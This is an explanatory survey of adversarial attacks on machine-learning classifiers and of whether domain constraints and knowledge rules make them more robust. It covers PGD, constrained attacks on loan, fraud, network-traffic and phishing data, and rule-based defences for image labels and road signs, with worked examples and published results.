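# How domain and perceptual knowledge shapes adversarial attacks, and whether it makes models more robust

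## How adversarial perturbations are computed and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. The standard examples come from image recognition, where a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Models that screen loan applications, flag card fraud or detect malware have the same weakness. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) puts the number of publications on the subject since 2014 at more than 10,000.

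A photograph with slightly altered pixels is still a photograph, but slightly altering the numbers in a loan record may produce a loan that no bank could have issued, because the monthly instalment no longer follows from the amount, interest rate and term. Researchers therefore build domain knowledge into the computation of attacks, using rules that valid inputs obey or, for images and sound, models of what people see and hear. An attack that must follow these rules has fewer changes to choose from, so it will often fool the model less. The model's robustness score then rises even though the model hasn't changed. Distinguishing this from a real improvement requires a few definitions.

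### What the attacker may change

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The attacker may want any error or only a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, which covers the whole model including its weights, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send queries and see the answers. The paper advises assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep the key secret.

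What the attacker is able to change becomes, in mathematical form, the perturbation set $S(x)$: all altered versions of the input $x$ that the threat model allows. The usual choice is a norm ball,

$$S(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $p$ fixes how to measure the change. With $p=\infty$, no single number in the input may move by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p=2$, the limit applies to ordinary straight-line distance. The ball rests on the assumption that changes this small leave the true class of the input alone, so that a change in the model's answer must be an error.

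Carlini and colleagues call this threat model highly limited, but they defend studying it because it is precise and because a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. The second reason depends on realistic attackers being able to make any change the ball permits. That is doubtful for loan records, because lending rules restrict the attacker's options.

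Other shapes of perturbation set exist. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, test image models against colour changes, spatial distortions and alterations bounded by LPIPS, a computed estimate of how different two images look to people. Where inputs obey rules, Simonetto and colleagues keep the ball and cut it down:

$$S_\Omega(x)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \models \Omega\}.$$

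Here $\Omega$ is the list of domain constraints and $\models$ means "satisfies". An altered input that satisfies the whole list is a feasible example. The list can name features that the attacker cannot alter, upper and lower bounds, types (a whole number, one category out of several) and relations between features. LCLD, a public dataset of loans from the American company Lending Club, has the relation

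$$I = \frac{L\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t-1}$$

between the instalment $I$, the loan amount $L$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the term in months $t$. A made-up loan of \$10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of \$332.14. Change any one of the four numbers alone and the record becomes infeasible.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the ball. Each of its steps, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, has the form

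$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The search starts at the original input or at a random point in the ball. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign of the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each number in the input to increase the loss, and the step moves every number by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. If the step leaves the ball, the projection $\Pi$ returns the search to the nearest point inside. For $p=\infty$, this means clipping each number to its allowed range. For example, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, four steps in the same direction bring a pixel from 100 to 108, and the projection undoes the fifth. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker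 checks whether the model's label has changed. If it hasn't, the attacker can start again from another random point.

PGD can miss an error that exists, because the loss has many separate local maxima inside the ball. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The maxima they found were far apart but had nearly the same loss values, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that no other attack using only gradients will do much better, though they concede that isolated higher maxima may exist. The experiment covers only image models and a plain $\ell_\infty$ ball. A relation like the instalment formula changes the search problem, because the feasible records then form a thin surface inside the ball and an ordinary gradient step immediately leaves it.

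Adversarial training turns the attack into a part of learning. It looks for the weights that minimise the loss on the worst input in each perturbation set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,x',y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch against the current weights, updates the weights on the altered inputs, and repeats this until training ends. The best models that Mądry and colleagues trained this way kept an accuracy above 89% on the digits and 46% on the photographs against the strongest attacks they tested.

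Adversarial retraining is simpler than adversarial training. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) describe it as running an attack once over the training data, adding the results to the data and training again. It works for models without gradients, such as decision trees, and avoids most of the computation of adversarial training, which they estimate at eight to ten times that of normal training. However, the added examples target the old model, and the procedure doesn't search for the new model's errors.

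### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, the numerical description that a model reads, from the problem space, which contains the real objects, such as program files, network traffic and sentences. A feature mapping converts each object into numbers. For software, this mapping usually can't be reversed, because many programs share one description and many descriptions belong to no program. An attacker who has computed an adversarial list of numbers may therefore have no program that matches it. Pierazzi and colleagues require an attack on a real object to use only changes the attacker can carry out, preserve the object's function, leave it looking plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code.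 Domain constraints in feature space approximate these requirements with rules about numbers.

### Five places where knowledge can enter an attack

Knowledge-guided machine learning uses scientific knowledge and data on an equal footing to train a model (Karpatne, Jia and Kumar, 2024, *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning*). For example, a model of lake temperature can learn from both measurements and the conservation of energy. The knowledge may shape the learning objective, the architecture or the pretraining. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) uses a broader term for the same practice and requires that the knowledge exist beforehand, separately from the data, and enter the learning process explicitly.

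An attack that obeys the instalment formula does not meet either definition by itself, because the formula only guides the search for inputs. The model can learn from the formula only if someone trains it on the inputs the attack finds.

The made-up loan shows where knowledge can enter. Suppose PGD lowers the amount to \$9,500 and raises the instalment to \$340, and the model now approves an application it had rejected. The formula gives an instalment of \$315.54 for that amount, so the record is infeasible.

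An attack can include knowledge as a term in its loss. It then maximises the model's error minus a penalty for the \$24.46 mismatch, so its gradient steps also push the numbers back towards agreement.

Domain knowledge can enter through the projection. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that assess fraud and credit risk, overwrites the instalment after every gradient step with the value that follows from the other three numbers. It also projects categories. If a step produces a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, the projection sets the largest share to one and the others to zero.

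Domain knowledge can limit which changes an attack may make. A borrower can ask for a different loan amount or term but cannot edit a credit bureau's records, so Zeng and colleagues multiply each update by a mask of zeros and ones that keeps every feature the borrower cannot change fixed. For attacks on real objects, the limit is a list of permitted operations, such as adding code to a program without removing any.

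Domain knowledge can also be applied after the search has finished, by looking for the record nearest to the final one that satisfies the rules. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) tried this with a commercial optimisation solver in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. On LCLD, plain PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of the loans, but none of the results were feasible. The solver made 2.43% of the cases feasible, and none of those still fooled the network. On a dataset of botnet traffic, it made every example feasible, but again none still fooled the network. Smaller corrections should in principle work better. For example, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) describes a pipeline that rounds values to whole numbers in the direction opposite to the perturbation, so that rounding cannot push them past a boundary.

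Finally, it can enter as a filter on the results, which discards the \$340 record and does nothing else. A softer version weights results instead of discarding them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called AURORA. An attack's success counts in full up to a threshold distance from the original record, then for progressively less, falling to a tenth at twice the threshold. Broken category rules add to the distance.

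A loss term, a projection and a limit on the moves all steer the search while it runs, so the search can focus on errors among feasible records. A filter does not influence the search, and a late repair hardly does.

### True and measured robust accuracy

The robust accuracy $A(f,S)$ of a model $f$ is the share of test inputs $x$ that $f$ classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set $S(x)$. An input counts as an error if even one of these changes makes $f$ misclassify it.

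The definition has a simple consequence. Let $S'$ be a smaller set, with every $S'(x)$ contained in $S(x)$. A model that is right on all of $S(x)$ is also right on all of $S'(x)$, so each input that counts as a success under $S$ counts as one under $S'$, and

$$A(f,S') \ge A(f,S).$$

Every domain constraint shrinks the set of allowed perturbations, which can raise the same model's robust accuracy but never lower it. If the constraint is true of the field, the higher figure is also more relevant, because it excludes attacks that nobody could carry out. But people write these constraints, often by hand, and *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, points out that an incomplete or badly specified list can admit invalid examples or restrict the attack too much. In the second case, the measured robust accuracy can overstate the model's robustness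 because the test excludes attacks that are possible.

Researchers usually can't compute $A(f,S)$ exactly, because they would have to check every point in $S(x)$ for each input $x$. Instead, they report the share of inputs on which a particular attack failed. If the attack stays within $S(x)$, every error it finds is real, but inputs where it misses an error still count as correct answers, so the reported share is never below $A(f,S)$.

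A weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues attacked a neural network trained on LCLD that had 68.3% accuracy on unaltered loans of the class they targeted. An existing constrained version of PGD left that accuracy unchanged. Their version, CAPGD, adapts its step size to the progress of the search, repairs the record at every step and starts from two different points. Under the same constraints and budget, it reduced the network's accuracy to 0.2%.

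A defence can also widen the gap, intentionally or not, by making the gradients useless to the search. This is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it can defeat a gradient-based attack without removing any adversarial perturbation. An attacker who is aware of the masking can estimate the gradients from queries or choose another loss. Researchers therefore call for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

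A common safeguard for image models is AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of different attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the leaderboard RobustBench. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that many models with good published results scored significantly worse when AutoAttack's creators tested them. Because the ensemble is fixed, it cannot replace an attack built for the defence being tested.

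### A worked count

The following numbers are invented. A model classifies 100 inputs correctly, and a researcher attacks all of them.

| Model | Attack and counting | Inputs fooled | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unconstrained; every result counts | 90 | 10% |
| Original | Same results; only feasible ones count | 10 | 90% |
| Original | Search inside the constraints | 70 | 30% |
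| Retrained | Search inside the constraints, run afresh on the new model | 40 | 60% |

Suppose an unconstrained attack fools the model on 90 of 100 inputs, but 80 of the altered inputs break a constraint. The researcher discards those 80 and reports an accuracy of 90%. That figure is high partly because the constraints shrink the set of allowed perturbations, and partly because the attack didn't search the smaller set properly. An attack that searches within the constraints succeeds on 70 inputs. The model and the set of feasible examples haven't changed, so the true robust accuracy was at most 30% even before this second attack. After the researcher retrains the model, the same constrained attack succeeds on 40 inputs. Only this change, from 30% to 60%, reflects a gain in robustness. Comparing the filtered 90% with the final 60% would wrongly suggest that retraining did harm.

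To show that knowledge made a model more robust, an evaluation must find that the new model does better than the old one on the same perturbation set, under an attack adapted to the new model. Slowing the attacker down does not count. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if adversarial examples take ten seconds to find on one model and one second on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, robustness has not increased.

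Zeng and colleagues supply a real counterpart to the invented count. They attacked one undefended neural network on LCLD with the same budget and counted the feasible examples that changed its prediction, averaged over three runs. Filtering the results of an unconstrained attack left 3.7. Overwriting the instalment at every step gave 2,071.0, and adding the mask that freezes features outside the borrower's control gave 2,832.3. (The overwriting comes after the clipping to the norm ball, so the instalment itself can end up outside the ball; the comparison with the filter is not perfectly like for like.)

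The last increase must come from hundreds of errors that the search without the mask missed, because a mask removes options and so cannot increase the true number of vulnerable records. The unmasked search probably missed them because it wasted effort on other rules that its projection did not enforce. About 22% of its results were infeasible, compared with none with the mask. On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online payments, the same mask reduced the count from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the model relying mostly on features the attacker cannot change.

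They also compared defences with the constraints and the mask held fixed, which meets the first half of the test. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which scores how well a model ranks rare cases, with 1 as the best value. On LCLD, adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, about the same as the undefended network's score without an attack (0.308). The gains were smaller on the two other datasets with constraints, from 0.412 to 0.453 and from 0.501 to 0.577, with standard deviations between 0.023 and 0.052 across the three runs.

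The second half of the test is less reliable here because training and evaluation both used versions of CAPGD, with ten steps in the evaluation. Carlini and colleagues warn that using the same attack for both is likely to overestimate robustness. The improvement on LCLD is large enough that some of it would probably remain under a stronger attack, but the experiment does not show how much.

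## The view that domain constraints protect a model

Someone attacking an image classifier can change each pixel independently, but the features of network traffic have to follow rules. For example, TCP and UDP are the internet's two main transport protocols, and only TCP uses flags to open and close a connection, so a UDP record with TCP flags set describes traffic that cannot exist. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) argue that such rules protect a model. Because the rules tie features together, one change forces others, which may undo the attack. A system can also check the rules itself and discard any record that breaks them, regardless of the model's output. If most published adversarial examples would fail such a check, results from image research overstate the danger to fields like network security.

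Testing whether domain constraints protect a model requires a list of those constraints. A lender can write down the formula for loan instalments, but nobody has fully listed the many rules that network traffic records follow, so Sheatsley and colleagues learn them from data.

### Learning the rules from data

Their method is Valiant's algorithm, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every rule that could hold and deletes those that the data contradict. With two yes-or-no features there are four candidate rules, called clauses:

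$$(x_1\lor x_2),\quad (x_1\lor\neg x_2),\quad (\neg x_1\lor x_2),\quad (\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2),$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". Suppose the data hold one record with both features false and one with both true. The first record contradicts $(x_1\lor x_2)$ and the second contradicts $(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$. The two surviving clauses together require the features to be equal, so the learned set of rules, or constraint theory, rejects any record in which they differ.

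The algorithm needs only valid records, which helps because ordinary datasets contain no examples of impossible traffic. But it assumes that the data are clean and cover the domain well. One corrupt record can make it discard a true rule, and it can keep a false rule if the data are missing a legitimate kind of record.

For categorical features, each clause names sets of values instead of true and false. Suppose the data contain the remote-login service SSH over TCP, the clock service NTP over UDP, and the address-lookup service DNS over both. Two clauses remain. The first, "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", excludes SSH over UDP. The second, "the protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS", excludes NTP over TCP.

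Continuous features need an extra step, in which a clustering algorithm called OPTICS groups each feature's observed values into ranges that then act as categories. This step was the slowest. On the network data, the whole process took just over three days, of which learning the clauses took three minutes.

Some of the learned rules match what experts know, such as that a connection the receiver refused carries zero bytes. Others only describe how the recorded attackers behaved. Under one such rule, connections with failed handshakes to a particular service are spread over many destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from attackers scanning a network. An attacker could break this rule without violating any protocol, so a theory that includes it excludes some possible attacks.

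### Why the loosest theory describes the strongest attacker

A theory is sound if every record it allows obeys the true rules, and complete if it allows every record that obeys them. Sheatsley and colleagues control the balance between soundness and completeness with a number $k$, the maximum number of values a clause may include for one feature. In their example, one feature takes the values A to D and the other takes 1 to 4, so there are 16 possible combinations. The data contain four of these: A4, B4, C4 and D1.

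| Largest set named, $k$ | Combinations admitted | Admitted beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | D2, D3, D4 |
| 2 | 5 | D4 |
| 3 | 4 | none |

With $k=1$ the only clause left is "the first feature is D or the second is 4". With $k=3$ the theory is sound but has memorised the data. It would reject every valid record that is not in the data, so an attacker could submit only copies of real records. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that raising $k$ never makes the theory accept a record that it rejected at a smaller $k$. The theory with $k=1$ therefore accepts at least as many records as any other, and they call an attacker who faces it the worst-case adversary. They run their experiments at this setting because they reason that a stricter theory would protect the model at least as much.

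A loose theory can miss real rules. In the example with SSH and NTP, each clause that names only one value per feature conflicts with some record in the data. Setting $k=1$ would leave no rules, so the theory would allow SSH over UDP.

"Worst case" here is relative only to the theories that the algorithm can learn. The attack may still search poorly, and the theory may still exclude inputs that a real attacker could send. When Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from the training data alone, their theories rejected 1.7% of the genuine test records for network traffic and 0.45% for phishing. As an automatic filter on a network with a million connections a day, the network-traffic theory would flag about 17,000 genuine records daily.

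### Repairing adversarial examples with a logic solver

Sheatsley and colleagues ran the experiments on two datasets. NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network records that goes back to 1999, contains benign traffic and four kinds of attack. The phishing dataset describes 5,000 fraudulent and 5,000 legitimate web pages. The number of possible clauses multiplies with every added feature, so the researchers cut the network data from 41 features to 11 and the phishing data from 48 to 10. The cut to the network data lowered the model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. The algorithm kept 5,330 clauses for the network data and 1,995 for the phishing data.

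They ran PGD and then tried to repair each result that broke a rule, using the Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a classic solver that looks for values satisfying a set of clauses. DPLL tries a value, works out what that value forces elsewhere, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. To keep the adversarial example mostly intact, the solver could change only the 20% of features (two of the 10 or 11) whose current values satisfied the fewest clauses. The altered record also had to stay within the values observed for its true class, so a traffic flood, for instance, kept the high packet rate that defines it.

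DPLL makes the record valid without using the model. The solver that repaired loan records after plain PGD also worked this way, and none of the records it repaired still fooled the network.

PGD usually changes every feature a little, and two free features may not be enough to repair that. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes one feature per step, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). It computes how each feature $i$ affects the model's output for a target class $\hat y$ and for all the other classes. With $J_{j,i}$ as the derivative of the output for class $j$ with respect to feature $i$, the score is

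$$S_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } J_{\hat y,i} \text{ and } \sum_{j\ne\hat y}J_{j,i} \text{ have the same sign,}\\[2pt] J_{\hat y,i}\cdot\big|\sum_{j\ne\hat y}J_{j,i}\big| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A feature scores zero if changing it would push the target class and its competitors in the same direction. The attack picks the feature with the largest absolute score, moves it one step in the direction of the score's sign, and repeats. DPLL then repairs any remaining rule violations.

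### What the 34% measures

When PGD ran for more than ten steps, between 60% and 82% of its examples broke the learned rules across the two datasets. This supports one part of the argument, that an evaluation counting every result of an ordinary attack, as image research does, would mostly count impossible records.

The claim about robustness is that enforcing the domain constraints restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. This figure comes from the phishing data and compares one model's accuracy on PGD's examples before and after the examples were repaired. The model did not change, and Sheatsley and colleagues note that they did nothing to secure it. The 34% therefore reflects a smaller set of permitted attacks and does not measure whether the model would resist any particular valid attack better than before.

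An example that still broke a rule after the repair counted as correctly classified, and DPLL failed to repair about 40% of PGD's examples on the phishing data. Since 40% is more than 34%, this counting rule alone could account for the entire gain. However, the two percentages may come from different numbers of steps, and the model would have classified some of the unrepaired examples correctly anyway.

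The runs with few steps give better evidence for the view. In those runs, DPLL repaired most of the examples, and the model then classified many of them correctly, so the repairs did undo attacks. But a search that took the rules into account from the start might have found other changes that survive repair.

Counting a discarded attack as a failure is reasonable when the deployed system discards invalid records. But the attacker then has to get past both the model and the check, and so has good reason to avoid producing invalid records. CSP partly avoids them. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples broke a rule, against nearly 60% for PGD, and DPLL could repair nearly all of them. CSP changes fewer features than PGD and produces almost none of the many unrepairable examples that raised the model's score under PGD.

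Sheatsley and colleagues also tried enforcing the rules at every step of the search. In some cases the valid records around an input formed what they call "archipelagos", small islands that the attack could not leave. They take this as a sign that attacks have much less room than unconstrained experiments suggest. The attack may equally have been trapped because its steps were small, since an attack that changes several linked features at once can cross from one island to another. MoEvA2 and CaFA, two later attacks built to obey constraints, test this explanation.

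### An earlier study with the opposite answer

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, had already used an attack that makes such jumps. They had expected constrained domains to resist attack better, but concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust". Three of the five authors also worked on the 2021 paper, and both papers use the NSL-KDD dataset.

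The rules in the 2020 paper are simpler. The researchers chose the transport protocol as the feature on which the others depend, then listed which features occur with each protocol in the training data. Their attack changes the most influential feature, checks it against these lists, and repairs the record to make it valid again before continuing. If the attack changes the service of a UDP record from TFTP to FTP, a file-transfer service that requires TCP, the repair switches the protocol to TCP and sets every feature that TCP records do not use to zero.

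In one run on NSL-KDD, the researchers attacked 3,884 malicious records that the model had not mistaken for benign traffic. The attack made the model label 99% to 100% of each type of malicious record as benign, changing an average of about four of the 123 numbers that encode a record. Success rates were similar on a second network dataset, UNSW-NB15, and on images of digits and traffic signs.

However, the model was easy to fool, since it had classified 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records in that test as benign before anyone altered them. The attack also exploited a quirk of the data. It often set the service to the chat protocol IRC and raised a count of operations on access-control files, because NSL-KDD records with these values are overwhelmingly benign.

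Nobody replayed the altered traffic to see whether it would still do harm. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that this is hard to verify, so they tested it indirectly. If some features are essential to the malicious behaviour, the attacker can't change them, so the researchers froze random sets of features and attacked again, producing more than 17 million adversarial examples. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features, and it was still just under 50% with five. The test shows that the model has weak points almost everywhere, but not that a working attack could use them, because the features that an intrusion depends on are not a random selection.

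The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The 34% comes from phishing data, which the 2020 paper did not use. On NSL-KDD, the 2021 paper's reduced list of 11 features leaves out the service, the protocol and the file-operation count, so the changes the earlier attack used most were unavailable. The 2021 paper also confines each record to the values seen for its own class, which the earlier rules do not. The 2021 paper's best-known figure comes from PGD with a repair at the end, whereas the 2020 attack made repairs throughout. The 2020 paper therefore shows that simple protocol rules are weak protection against an attack that follows them. Neither paper shows whether thousands of learned clauses with class limits would have stopped the same attack.

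### Rules as a check on the model's answers

Rules can also apply to a model's outputs. A multi-label classifier can assign several logically related labels to one image, such as "cat" and "animal". If an attack removes "animal" but leaves "cat", the output contradicts the rule that every cat is an animal. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) uses such contradictions to detect adversarial examples.

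To train a network on a logical rule, one has to turn the rule into a number. A common translation scores the violation of "every cat is an animal" as

$$v = p_{\text{cat}}\,(1-p_{\text{animal}}),$$

where each $p$ is the model's confidence in a label. A confidence of 0.9 in "cat" and 0.2 in "animal" gives a violation of 0.72. If the confidence in "animal" is 0.95, the violation is only 0.045. Added to the training loss, this score teaches the model to give consistent answers, and because it requires no correct label it also works on unlabelled images. When the model is in use, the same score can serve as an alarm, and the system refuses to answer if the violation is too large.

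Melacci and colleagues used no knowledge of attacks in training and were surprised at how well the rules helped to detect adversarial examples. They add that this holds "especially if such constraints are not known to the attacker", and they built an adaptive attack that uses the rules. The qualification is serious because Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and because rules like "every cat is an animal" are easy to guess.

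An attacker who knows the rule can add the violation score to the attack's loss and search for a wrong answer that is consistent with it. For example, changing "cat, animal" to "dog, animal" breaks no rule about cats and animals. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that what appears to be the same defence needs a super-class such as "animal" to build its rejection rules. The natural way to evade this defence is therefore to cause an error within one super-class. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) develops attacks that keep the predicted labels consistent with their known relations.

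The defence does limit which wrong sets of labels an attacker can produce. How much this helps depends on the rules. If they tie each label to several others, the attacker must change many labels at once to keep them consistent, whereas rules that only define a few broad categories still allow many consistent errors.

### Combining a classifier with separate detectors

The rules about cats and animals compare outputs of the same network, so one attack can change all of those outputs. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) adds separate models that look for related evidence. Its system, KEMLP, recognises road signs. It runs weaker detectors for properties such as shape and content alongside the main classifier, and rules connect their outputs to the answer. "A stop sign is an octagon" is a preventive rule, which makes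 the answer "stop sign" suspect if no octagon is detected. A permissive rule applies when a detected property is enough to identify the sign.

For a yes-or-no question, the system scores each possible answer $o$ by adding up weights:

$$P(o)\propto \exp\Big(b_o+w_*\mathbb 1[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i\mathbb 1[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j\mathbb 1[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big).$$

Here $s_*$ is the main model's answer, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the detectors' outputs under permissive and preventive rules, $b_o$ is a fixed bias, and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is one if the statement in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The weights come from training data. In an invented example, the main model predicts a stop sign with weight 1, the octagon detector finds no octagon with weight 2, and the biases are zero. "Stop sign" scores 1 because it agrees with the main model but breaks the rule that stop signs are octagons. "No stop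 sign" scores 2 because it satisfies the rule but disagrees with the main model. The probability of a stop sign is therefore $e/(e+e^2)\approx 0.27$, so the system outputs "no stop sign" despite the main model's answer.

Gürel and colleagues prove that under certain conditions enough detectors make up for a main model that fails completely under attack. In their simplest case there are $n$ detectors of each kind. Each one fires with probability $\alpha$ when it should and $\epsilon$ when it shouldn't, on clean and attacked inputs alike. The system's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of input, is then at least

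$$1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big).$$

Five detectors of each kind with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\epsilon=0.2$ would guarantee about 97%. The proof assumes that the detectors err independently and that attacks do not degrade them. Those assumptions are plausible if the attacker targets only the main model, but an attacker who also targets the detectors would try to break both assumptions.

The experiments used 12 types of German road signs. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the main model alone and of the full system. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted change to a pixel value.

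| Main model | Unaltered signs | $\varepsilon=8$ | $\varepsilon=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4 → 98.3 | 43.1 → 71.8 | 3.6 → 26.1 |
| Adversarial training at $\varepsilon=8$ | 93.7 → 96.8 | 71.8 → 81.6 | 13.0 → 30.6 |
| Adversarial training at $\varepsilon=32$ | 74.7 → 91.5 | 65.6 → 83.2 | 29.0 → 41.9 |

The system raised the ordinary model's accuracy against physical attacks on stop signs from 5% to 87.5%. All the results of that test are multiples of 2.5%, which fits a test set of about 40 images. Accuracy also rose under simulated fog and snow, which the defence was not designed to handle.

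Unlike the 34% on phishing data, these gains come from changing the defence while the permitted perturbations stay the same. However, the white-box attacks in the table, which had full access to the main model, did not target the detectors or the rules. The ordinary model with detectors and the adversarially trained model without them both score 71.8% at $\varepsilon=8$, but the adversarially trained model's score is stronger evidence of robustness because the attack was computed against its entire defence.

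Gürel and colleagues also report gains against black-box attacks, in which the attacker trains a copy of the whole system from its answers, attacks the copy, and transfers the results to the original. Such an attacker learns something about the rules indirectly, but the copy can differ from the original in ways that make the attack fail. A full adaptive attack would search for one perturbation that makes the main classifier output "stop sign" and the shape detector output "octagon". That is harder than fooling one model, particularly if the detector uses traditional edge-finding methods that respond to different features of the image. But the reported accuracies are still upper limits on the system's accuracy against an attacker who knew all of its parts.

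## The view that the protection vanishes when the attack knows the constraints

An attack on a constrained model can fail because no misclassified input satisfies the constraints, or because the attack searches badly. Proponents of the opposing view attribute most of the low success rates to poor search. They argue that the attacks that made constrained models look safe either ignored the constraints or enforced them only at the end, when repairing the input tends to undo the misclassification. If they are right, an attack that uses the constraints throughout its search should succeed almost as often as an unconstrained attack.

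Simonetto and colleagues argued for this view in 2021 with two attacks, C-PGD and MoEvA2. Both accept any constraints a user can write in a small formal language.

### Turning a constraint into a penalty

To follow a rule, a search needs a measure of how badly a record breaks it. Simonetto and colleagues' language builds rules from numeric expressions. An expression can be a constant, a feature, a feature's value before the attack, or a combination of these using the four arithmetic operations. A constraint compares two expressions or requires a feature to take one of several listed values, and constraints can be joined with "and" and "or". Because expressions can include a feature's original value, the language also covers rules about how a feature changes, such as "this count may only go up".

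Each constraint then translates into a penalty that is zero if the record satisfies it and otherwise grows with the violation.

| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a\le b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b)$ |
| $a<b$ | $\max(0,\,a-b+\tau)$, with $\tau$ a tiny number |
| $a=b$ | $\lvert a-b\rvert$ |
| $a$ is one of $v_1,\dots,v_k$ | distance from $a$ to the nearest $v_i$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | sum of the two penalties |
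| $A$ or $B$ | the smaller of the two penalties |

The loan of \$10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of \$332.14. If an attack cuts the loan to \$9,500 and leaves the instalment alone, the formula gives \$315.54, so the equality has a penalty of 16.61 (calculated before rounding the instalments). The framework assumes features rescaled to between 0 and 1, which makes the penalty much smaller. If instalments in the data ran from zero to \$1,500, it would be about 0.011.

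The search can reduce this penalty by lowering the instalment or raising the loan. Each dollar taken off the instalment removes a dollar of the mismatch, while each dollar added to the loan removes only 3.3 cents and also reverses the change meant to fool the model. A good constrained attack has to make the record consistent again by changing features that don't undo its progress against the model.

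### C-PGD puts the penalties in the loss

C-PGD, or Constrained Projected Gradient Descent, subtracts the penalties from the loss that PGD maximises. It looks for the perturbation

$$\underset{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;\Big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\sum_{\omega\in\Omega}\text{penalty}(x+\delta,\omega)\Big].$$

Only convex penalties, roughly those shaped like a single bowl, enter the gradient. For the rest, a repair function corrects the features after the step. The instalment formula needs this repair because it multiplies the loan amount by a curved function of the rate and term.

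Simonetto and colleagues attacked 4,000 rejected loans from LCLD and 389 botnet records from CTU-13, a dataset of traffic at a Czech university. They specified ten relations between features for the loans and 360 for the botnet data. The table gives the percentage of records for which each attack satisfied the constraints, fooled the neural network, or did both with the same altered record.

| Network | Attack | Satisfied constraints | Fooled the network | Both |
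|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0 | 22.20 | 0 |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.68 | 22.03 | 9.85 |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100 | 99.90 | 97.48 |
| Botnet | PGD | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0 | 17.57 | 0 |
| Botnet | MoEvA2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

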